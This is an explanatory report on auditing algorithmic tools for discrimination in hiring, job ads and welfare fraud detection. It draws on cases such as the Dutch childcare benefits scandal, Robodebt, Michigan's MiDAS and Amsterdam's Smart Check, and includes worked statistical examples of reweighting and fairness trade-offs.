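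European equality bodies have since looked at job adverts on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness ran tests in six countries and found that Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women (CNN, carried by KVIA). In February 2025 the Dutch human rights institute found that this was indirect sex discrimination (MediaLaws). It did not find age discrimination, and Meta disputed the institute's authority over the company (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). The French rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion about sex discrimination that October, which Meta rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The watchdog had recommended changes within three months (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*).

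### Reviewers who depart from the score

Organisations often defend a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision. Human review helps only if reviewers correct the tool's mistakes equally well for everyone. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants in each of two groups, and judges overrule it for 10 in the first group and 20 in the second. An audit of the recommendations would find no gap, but twice as many of these defendants would stay in jail in the second group as in the first.

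A 2011 Kentucky law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants whom a risk score rated low or moderate, but judges could overrule it. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges did so more often for Black defendants with a moderate rating than for similar White defendants. Judges in counties with larger White populations also changed their practice more after the law took effect, which widened the racial gap across the state. The first finding does not prove prejudice, because judges may have known relevant facts that were missing from the data, but it shows that the same score could lead to different treatment.

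*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. This was not necessarily a mistake. Risk scores don't measure blame, and courts have long considered young people less to blame even though they are more likely to reoffend.

Reviewers can also narrow a gap, as Allegheny County's call screeners did with the racial gap in investigations, but at the Dutch student finance agency the gap grew after staff chose whom to visit. An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are narrowing or widening a gap if it records the score, the reviewer's decision and the reason whenever a reviewer overrules the score. It can then compare how often reviewers overrule the same score for different groups, and check the outcomes where it can observe them.

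### A hiring process from end to end

Few audits follow people through a whole process. *Applied and Filtered*, published in August 2026, does this for Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, which finds candidates for local employers. Its staff search a database run by the company TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send employers a shortlist. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022.

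Overall, men and women seemed to fare equally. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. This evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' final decisions. With more than about 3,300 hires, a 1.7-point gap would normally be statistically significant, so the records probably contain fewer.

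The shortlists, for which the agency has much more data, were less equal. The ratio in the table is women's shortlisting rate divided by men's.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
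| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for mid-salary and full-time ones, where the ratio fell below the four-fifths threshold. Women also matched with vacancies that paid an average of €1,147 a year less, and this gap appeared within 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. According to the audit, the system would have passed a check of overall rates, of the kind New York City requires for hiring tools.

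People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but the data contained none. The agency may have failed to register them or screened them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by age and sex, and nobody recorded which filters they used, so the agency cannot rule out that staff excluded older people deliberately.

The company did not tell the agency or the auditor how its software matches and ranks candidates, or whether it had tested the results for bias. The auditor therefore could not separate the effects of the software, the staff and the pool of candidates. The auditor also had no data on skills or experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's sex. The auditor says that the gap in full-time jobs cannot reflect women's preferences, because staff choose the matches. But preferences could explain part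 of the gap if staff considered the hours each candidate wanted.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed over time, falling from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. The lower overall rate alone would have roughly halved the gap, so women's relative position probably improved, although the audit could not establish why. An audit of 2017 alone would have reached a very different conclusion from an audit of 2022 alone.

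### When every employer uses the same tool

Even an employer that checks its whole process sees only its own decisions. Human discrimination varies a great deal between employers, so an applicant whose accent one recruiter dislikes can try another company, where the recruiter may not mind. In the large correspondence audit by Kline, Rose and Walters, the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost.

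A shared tool can remove that second chance. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will reject only about one qualified applicant in ten million (0.2^10). If they all use the same model with the same instructions and cut-off, all ten will reject the same 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one of them would not reveal the difference. Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture.

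Buying from different companies may not solve the problem. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) compared commercial systems for processing text, speech and images. It found that some people received a wrong result from every available system, and that improving individual systems rarely helped them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. The dialect penalty that Törnberg found in every model may be an example of such a shared error in hiring.

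These studies show that the conditions for exclusion exist, but they do not measure how many people real employers have shut out. Measuring this would require linking each applicant's results across many companies, which seldom share such data. Employers set different cut-offs and advertise different jobs, so outcomes will usually fall between the two extremes in the example.

Monoculture does not necessarily reduce employment. If employers have a fixed number of jobs, someone else gets each job that a wrongly rejected applicant loses. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that a shared tool can even match more applicants with their first choice of employer, because those with high scores get offers everywhere and can choose among them. Monoculture harms the people the tool underrates, who may apply to dozens of companies without knowing that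 the same model rejected them each time.

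## Checking what happens to people wrongly flagged for benefit fraud

Anyone examining a fraud-detection tool needs to know how many honest claimants it flags and what the agency then does to them. A wrong flag can harm a claimant much more than a lost interview harms a job applicant, and the claimant has no other government to turn to, whereas the applicant can try another employer.

### Why most fraud flags are wrong

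Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its tool catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 9,800 | 11,400 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 88,200 | 88,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged claims are fraudulent (1,600 ÷ 11,400). Reducing the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise that share to 62%. If fraud were rarer, the share would fall. With a fraud rate of 0.1% and the original 10% false positive rate, less than 1% of flags would be correct.

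Tools can also do worse in use than in trials. The Guardian reported in June 2024 on a tool that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to select housing benefit claims for review. In a pilot, 64% of the claims it flagged had the wrong payment amount, but over the next three years 34% to 37% did. Officials investigated more than 200,000 people whose claims were correct.

Who bears the burden of proof affects how many of the 9,800 honest claimants in the example lose their benefits, even when the tool and its error rates stay the same. If the agency must prove fraud before it stops a payment, and its investigators get 2% of the honest cases wrong, 196 honest people lose their benefits. If claimants must prove their innocence instead, and 30% of the honest ones never see the letter or no longer have the paperwork, 2,940 lose their benefits.

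### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government subsidises day care, covering up to 90% of the cost for low-income households. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check. *AI & Social Welfare* (2025), a briefing for charitable funders from the European AI & Society Fund, reports that the model rated non-Dutch nationals as a higher risk. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

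*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to be suspected of fraud. The model cannot have caused all of this disparity, because officials also chose cases themselves. One anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency.

Parents under suspicion had to prove that they were entitled to the money, often without learning which document was missing. The tax authority also read the law as all or nothing. Suppose day care cost €10,000, the state paid €9,000 and the parent owed the remaining €1,000 but could prove paying only €800. Under a proportionate rule, the cost would count as €9,800, the benefit would be 90% of that (€8,820) and the parent would repay €180. The tax authority instead reclaimed the full €9,000. The highest administrative court upheld this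 reading until October 2019.

Officials refused ordinary payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. Gilman cites research showing that the government could produce no evidence of wrongful intent in 94% of cases. Families went into debt and lost their homes, and more than 1,600 children went into foster care, though other problems may have contributed to some of those removals. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

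It is still unclear how many people the state harmed. Gilman puts the number of accused parents at up to 30,000. The state had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to parliament. But at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not victims, according to people closely involved in the process cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

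The government counted parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their benefit without first sending a warning letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records showed that many parents had received this letter, but the responsible politicians stopped staff from using those records, partly because they feared seeming to mistrust parents again. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, there were about 24,000 real victims, and at least €600 million went to 20,000 other people, who each received a minimum of €30,000. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the government does not plan to reclaim the money.

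Many parents are still waiting for a final settlement. Those who completed a full review received about €40,400 on average, and the operation as a whole had cost some €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Judges had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them. The foundation that handles many claims for additional damage settles about 300 a month and would need to settle 675 a month to make every offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

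In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state had also acted unlawfully towards one mother's children. The state had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight years, and she lost her home twice. Van Arendonk (2026), in *Rechter oordeelt*, reports that the court has yet to set damages and that the ruling does not automatically cover other children. On 3 December three members of parliament questioned the government about the decision (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

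### Robodebt and the averaged income

In 2015 the Australian government introduced a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Its software, which used no machine learning, compared people's benefit records with their tax records and sent a debt notice when the two seemed to disagree.

Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, so the program spread the income evenly across fortnights. Suppose a claimant earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and received A$550 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. The claimant's earnings for the year were A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

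| For each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The apparent debt over 13 fortnights is A$5,850, although the claimant reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people who move in and out of work rarely have.

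Staff had previously reviewed such discrepancies, but the new scheme left it to claimants to disprove the debt. Some clicked "next" on the website without realising that they were admitting the debt. Between 2016 and 2020 more than 526,000 people received notices, according to Gilman, who links at least three suicides to the scheme. The notices generally alleged an overpayment rather than fraud, but a later royal commission found that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals". The commission put actual fraud at less than 0.1% of cases.

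Individual appeals did little to stop the scheme. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants never learned of them. The scheme ended only in November 2019, after a challenge in the Federal Court. In 2020 the government announced refunds for more than 380,000 people, in a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

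### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a $47 million computer system called MiDAS and laid off about a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. MiDAS made the same kind of averaging error as Robodebt, spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first eight weeks and truthfully reported no income for the next five would seem to have hidden $400 a week.

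According to Gilman, MiDAS then put a questionnaire in the flagged person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Because MiDAS searched up to six years of records, many of the people it flagged had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to log in. The agency did not write, email or phone to alert them. If they failed to reply, or answered "yes" to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud.

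The agency then demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the benefit, plus interest. Its letters gave no factual basis for the finding and often went to old addresses. Most people learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. More than 90% of calls to the helpline went unanswered. The agency seized tax refunds and took money from people's wages, and its annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. Gilman's article gives two figures for the resulting bankruptcies, more than 1,000 and more than 11,000, so the true number is uncertain.

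Michigan used its MiDAS unemployment system to accuse over 40,000 people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. When the state reviewed about 22,000 of the system's findings, 93% were wrong. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) gives the results of a fuller review, which also covered cases that staff had helped to decide.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Wrong |
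|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that involved staff were wrong far less often than those that didn't, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Human involvement was still a weak safeguard, because nearly half of the findings that involved staff were wrong.

In 2017 Michigan refunded $20.8 million and passed a law requiring a human to take part in fraud findings. A class action against the agency ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024, and two of the contractors together paid $180,000 in another case. A further $55 million settlement, for people who had to repay before the agency had resolved their appeals, still needed final approval in April 2025.

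### What the software did and what officials decided

People often describe all three scandals as failures of an algorithm, but the software played a different part in each.

| | The software's part | Decisions in law and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ranked applications for checking, partly by nationality | Full repayment for small errors; parents had to prove entitlement |
| Australia | Averaged income and issued debt notices | Averages accepted as proof of debt; staff checks removed |
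| Michigan | Averaged income, found fraud and imposed penalties | Silence treated as guilt; fourfold penalties; investigators laid off |

Removing nationality from the Dutch model would have changed which families the authority checked, but a family with a missing receipt would still have had to repay everything. In Australia and Michigan, averaging created false debts, so correct arithmetic would have prevented many of them. But the averages caused harm because officials treated them as proof rather than as a reason to ask for payslips. Automation also allowed harm on this scale, because staff handling cases one at a time could not have sent notices so quickly.

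### Four models that learned from past cases

Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules. Several European agencies have used machine learning to choose whom to investigate, which adds a further problem because the models are trained on past investigations. The table compares four of these systems.

| | Groups at greater risk of a flag | Gaps in testing | Agency's response | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
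| Rotterdam | Women, parents, people with poor Dutch | No direct data on ethnic origin | Stopped using the model | Out of use since 2021 |
| Denmark | People with foreign ties or unusual households | Outcomes for any demographic group | Data too sensitive; disclosure would help fraudsters | Agency has refused a joint audit |
| Sweden | Women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners | Recent versions of the model | Said that it followed the law | Suspended in 2025 |
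| UK advances model | Older claimants, non-UK nationals | Race, sex, religion, sexual orientation | An employee makes every decision | In use; DWP has promised retraining |

The Rotterdam model is the easiest to examine, because journalists obtained its code, its training data and the model itself. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, an interactive website based on their investigation, lets visitors see how a change in someone's details alters the score. The journalists could therefore measure the effect of language skill, which can indicate ethnicity. The city's audit office had already warned about bias in 2021. (Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check.)

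The Danish welfare agency uses about 60 models, and Amnesty International examined redacted documents on four of them. GIJN's *How We Did It* describes one, Really Single, which predicts whether people who claim benefits for single people live alone. Its inputs include "atypical" living arrangements, which could count against migrant families with several generations in one home. Another, Model Abroad, uses citizenship and ties to countries outside Europe to look for people who have left the country but still receive payments.

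Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports that 90% of the cases opened because of Model Abroad turned out not to involve fraud. That means many wrongful investigations, but the model could still be much better than chance. If only 1% of recipients had secretly moved away, a model that was right 10% of the time would be ten times better than picking recipients at random. The figure also doesn't show whether foreigners were wrongly flagged more often than Danes. The agency told Amnesty that it holds no demographic data on the people it flags and overwrites its records of high-risk cases, so it could not check this itself.

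Sweden's model flagged possible fraud among parents who claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found in 2024 that the model disproportionately flagged marginalised groups. The social insurance agency suspended it in 2025, while the national data protection authority was investigating.

In Britain, DWP's first fairness analysis of its model for Universal Credit advances found disparities in every characteristic it examined: age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* notes that the 2024 analysis did not consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion. DWP has a reasonable answer, because its employees do not see which cases the model sent them. Amnesty also objects that DWP may have built systems that are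 "untestable for discrimination" and then used the lack of data as a defence.

The model's benefits also look small. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model leads staff to reject less than 0.2% of applications, and that DWP would not say whether the savings exceed the cost. DWP says its wider controls prevented far more fraud indirectly. The model assessed about a million people in one year, according to *Welfare Data Watch*, a website from the British privacy campaign Big Brother Watch. DWP was due to publish details of the retraining during 2026.

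### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government lost a court case over System Risk Indication (SyRI), a well-known fraud-detection system, on grounds other than discrimination. SyRI combined records from the tax authority, municipalities, welfare agencies and other public bodies to find people worth investigating.

*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how the SyRI system worked. A foundation replaced the names in the records with codes, merged the files and compared them with a secret set of risk indicators. It then restored the names in suspicious cases and passed them to the welfare ministry for further analysis. The government gave only a few examples of the indicators, such as a sharp rise in someone's bank balance or the ownership of several garages.

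Six organisations sued, including a trade union and a group of human rights lawyers. In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight benefit fraud. But the law let the state use 17 broad categories of data, did not require it to tell people that it had analysed their records, and kept the risk model secret even from the judges. The court therefore could not conclude that the intrusion was necessary and proportionate.

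The court saw a risk of discrimination, because the state had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods and the system might have linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background. But it did not find that SyRI had actually made such links. Gilman writes that SyRI had elements of machine learning, but the court saw no sign that it used data mining or "deep learning" in practice, though the law would have allowed both.

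Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the judgment's immediate effects are limited because it depends on the circumstances of the case. A government could try again with a narrower law and a model that courts can inspect. Such a system might respect the right to privacy but still flag one group far more often than another.

### Do such tools punish the poor?

In *Automating Inequality*, which also criticises Allegheny County's screening tool, Eubanks argues that these failures continue a long history. In her view, digital tools, like the nineteenth-century poorhouse, are used to watch, sort and punish poor people, and make it easier for everyone else to avoid dealing with poverty.

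One of her main cases is Indiana, which in 2006 signed a contract worth more than $1 billion with a group of companies led by IBM to automate decisions on food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance) and cash aid. Call centres and online forms replaced caseworkers who had known their clients. If a document went missing or someone missed a call, the system could record a "failure to cooperate" and end the benefit. One woman, Omega Young, lost her Medicaid after missing an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer, and her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

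Eubanks reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three. That figure alone does not show that eligible people lost out, because the number of applications may have changed too. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer, 2023) provides stronger evidence by comparing counties that received the automated system with those that had not when the state stopped expanding it. A year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% for food stamps, 24% for cash aid and 4% for Medicaid. The people who dropped out when they had to renew their benefits tended to be needier.

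This supports what Eubanks says about the effects of automation, but is weaker evidence about its purpose. Indiana's officials said they wanted to reduce fraud, waste and delays in a welfare system with serious problems. They cancelled IBM's contract in 2009 and later won $78 million in damages from the company, which suggests they did not want the system to fail as it did. Still, an agency can punish poor people without intending to if it saves money whenever they make a mistake and has little reason to look for its own mistakes.

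Gilman builds on Eubanks's work and criticises what she calls a "fraud-first" presumption, under which agencies treat claimants as suspects. She proposes a "support-first" approach, with simpler applications, testing before launch, published data and human oversight. She also thinks individual hearings cannot protect people from a faulty system, because each hearing settles one case while the system keeps producing more. The unpublished Robodebt rulings are an example of this.

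### The case for looking for fraud

Some benefit fraud is large and organised. Gilman herself cites an official estimate that criminals took between $100 billion and $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, 11% to 15% of the total paid. Much of the stolen money went to gangs that used stolen identities. An agency can fight that kind of fraud by checking identities before it pays, which is very different from searching years of old records for mistakes by real claimants.

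However, the two problems are not always easy to separate. When DWP let people apply online for Universal Credit advances, it made emergency money easier to get for both honest claimants and fraudsters. Trendall reports about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million. Removing checks altogether would be expensive, and large losses can weaken public support for the benefits.

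The simplest alternative to a risk model is to check claims at random, as the Dutch student finance agency has done since 2023. Random checks share the burden evenly between groups. But in the example of 100,000 claims, 11,400 random checks would find about 228 frauds, compared with 1,600 for the tool, and would affect about 11,170 honest people instead of 9,800. An agency can also use a risk model for most checks and select a small share at random, as the American tax agency does.

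Either method will mostly select honest people, so the agency also has to limit the harm a check can do to them. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires a hearing before the government cuts off welfare payments. A claimant who keeps receiving money during the dispute can pay the rent while looking for old payslips. The agency may lose some money to people who turn out to be ineligible, and it should count that loss as a cost of the safeguard.

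## Correcting a tool and testing whether the correction holds

To change who is wrongly flagged, and not just limit the harm of a wrong flag, an organisation has to change its data, the way it trains the model, the cut-off or the model itself. A correction that works on old records can still fail on new cases, as Amsterdam found when it tried a corrected model on real welfare applicants.

### Where to make the change

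The most thorough correction is to change what the tool predicts or the data it learns from, as researchers did when they retrained the hospital tool to predict illness instead of cost. But this requires a better outcome to predict or records of people the data missed, and either can be expensive or impossible to get.

An organisation that has to keep its existing records can reweight them, so that some count for more than others in training. It needs to know which group each person in the training data belongs to, but not the groups of the people it scores later. However, the weights depend on an assumption about how often each group really has the outcome.

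A designer can also constrain the training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Constrained training adds a penalty for the gap between groups and minimises the total:

errors + λ × gap

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to reducing the gap. When λ is zero, the result is the ordinary model, and higher values give smaller gaps and usually more errors. This method also needs group records, and a gap that closes in the training data may reopen among new applicants.

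Setting a different cut-off for each group requires no retraining. A court could flag women who score seven or higher on COMPAS and men who score five or higher, so that both are flagged at about the same risk. But staff must know each person's group when they decide, and people with the same score are treated differently, which the law often forbids when the groups are defined by race.

Finally, the organisation can train many models, discard those that perform noticeably worse than its present one, and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap between groups. It needs group records only to compare the finished models. However, it may find little improvement, and the chosen model's small gap in the test may be partly due to luck.

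### How reweighting works

The standard formula gives each record this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose the training data covers 100 people, and investigators flagged 10 of the 60 in Group A and 20 of the 40 in Group B. Group A makes up 60% of the records, flagged people make up 30%, and flagged people in Group A make up 10%. Each flagged record in Group A therefore gets a weight of 1.8 (0.6 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1).

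| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 10 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Group A, not flagged | 50 | 0.84 | 42 |
| Group B, flagged | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Group B, not flagged | 20 | 1.4 | 28 |

Before weighting, 17% of Group A and 50% of Group B were flagged. After weighting, the rate was 30% in both groups (18 of 60 in Group A and 12 of 40 in Group B).

Reweighting helps if the true error rates are equal and investigators flagged Group B more often because they looked harder or judged more harshly. If Group B's cases really did contain more errors, reweighting will make the model underestimate Group B's error rate. The formula gives the same weights either way, so the organisation needs other evidence, such as random checks, to tell which is true.

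### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). At the time, caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

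The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type designed to let people see how it reaches a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality, age and obvious proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, says that one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

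A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. In March 2022 the council called for the project to end, arguing that the tool was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

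| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap in false positive rates was much larger, at 70%. By the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse, because flags on them were wrong more often.

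Applicants with non-Western nationalities were wrongly flagged almost twice as often as those with Western nationalities, an even wider gap. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by Western or non-Western nationality, shifting the weights in the same direction as the formula above. The figures in the table imply that investigators considered 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications worth investigating. The city could not tell how much of that difference was real and admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

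After the correction, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often on the old applications, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, also warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

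### The live pilot

The mid-2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals.

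The tool probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. If the true rates were 50% in the training data and 7% in practice, and the cases were otherwise alike, an application that scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the cut-off, but that this would not explain why the bias reversed.

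The reversal could be partly chance. The published accounts give no error ranges, but a rough calculation is possible. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrong flags for women and 80 for men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six, or one time in thirty if the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the 10% case, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had.

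The pilot therefore gives good reason to doubt that the correction held, but it does not prove that the model had become biased against women and Dutch nationals. The earlier success is also uncertain, because when the city re-ran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce how it had split the data into training and test sets.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the project in November 2023. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

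Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* treats the case as a test of responsible AI because the city had followed the usual advice closely. The case is a warning about relying on old data, but it is weaker evidence that no correction can work, because the city tried one method, for one characteristic, with a cut-off that was probably wrong.

### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

Reweighting changes the data to try to make the model fairer. A developer can also search directly for a less discriminatory alternative, a tool that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Such tools can exist because two models may make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people.

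Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and 300 in each group are reliable. Two models each accept 20 unreliable people per group and refuse 80 reliable people in total.

| | Reliable people refused, Group A | Reliable people refused, Group B | Approval rate, Group A | Approval rate, Group B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 20 | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| Model 2 | 40 | 40 | 56% | 56% | 88% |

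Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that as long as a model falls short of the best possible accuracy, other models will do about as well overall while making different predictions. A developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find one with a smaller gap, though finding the one with the smallest gap is hard. The developer should still look at how the chosen model works. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions, although one was influenced by gender and the other relied on income and tax history.

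Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate the point at which making selection rates more equal must make a tool less useful. They measure usefulness as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, with the latter weighted by how much a false positive matters. Suppose that weight is one, and two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%. A perfect tool selects 500 people from the first group and 300 from the second, and scores 100%. Wrongly selecting another 200 people from the second group equalises the selection rates with the smallest drop in score. The false positive rate rises to 17% (200 of 1,200), and the score falls to 83%.

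In principle, any tool that scores below 83% could therefore be replaced by one that is at least as useful and has no gap. A tool that catches 60% of true cases and wrongly selects 20% of everyone else scores 40%, well below that limit. But the calculation selects people by their actual outcomes, which a real tool has to predict, so it doesn't show that anyone can build a better tool, only that one is mathematically possible.

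### How much a search achieves

To see what a simple search can find, Laufer and colleagues trained thousands of versions of the same model by resampling the training records or changing the random numbers used in training. They took up to 100 versions at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap on a second set of data, and tested it on a third. The table compares the selected versions with the average version at predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year.

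| Model and source of variation | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled records | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, resampled records | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest, new random numbers | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |
| Random forest, resampled records | −1.0 point | +1.2 points |

The random forest became both fairer and more useful, but only slightly. On a smaller set of German credit data, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no significant improvement. Both searches were narrow because every version had the same inputs and design. A developer who also varied the inputs might find more improvement.

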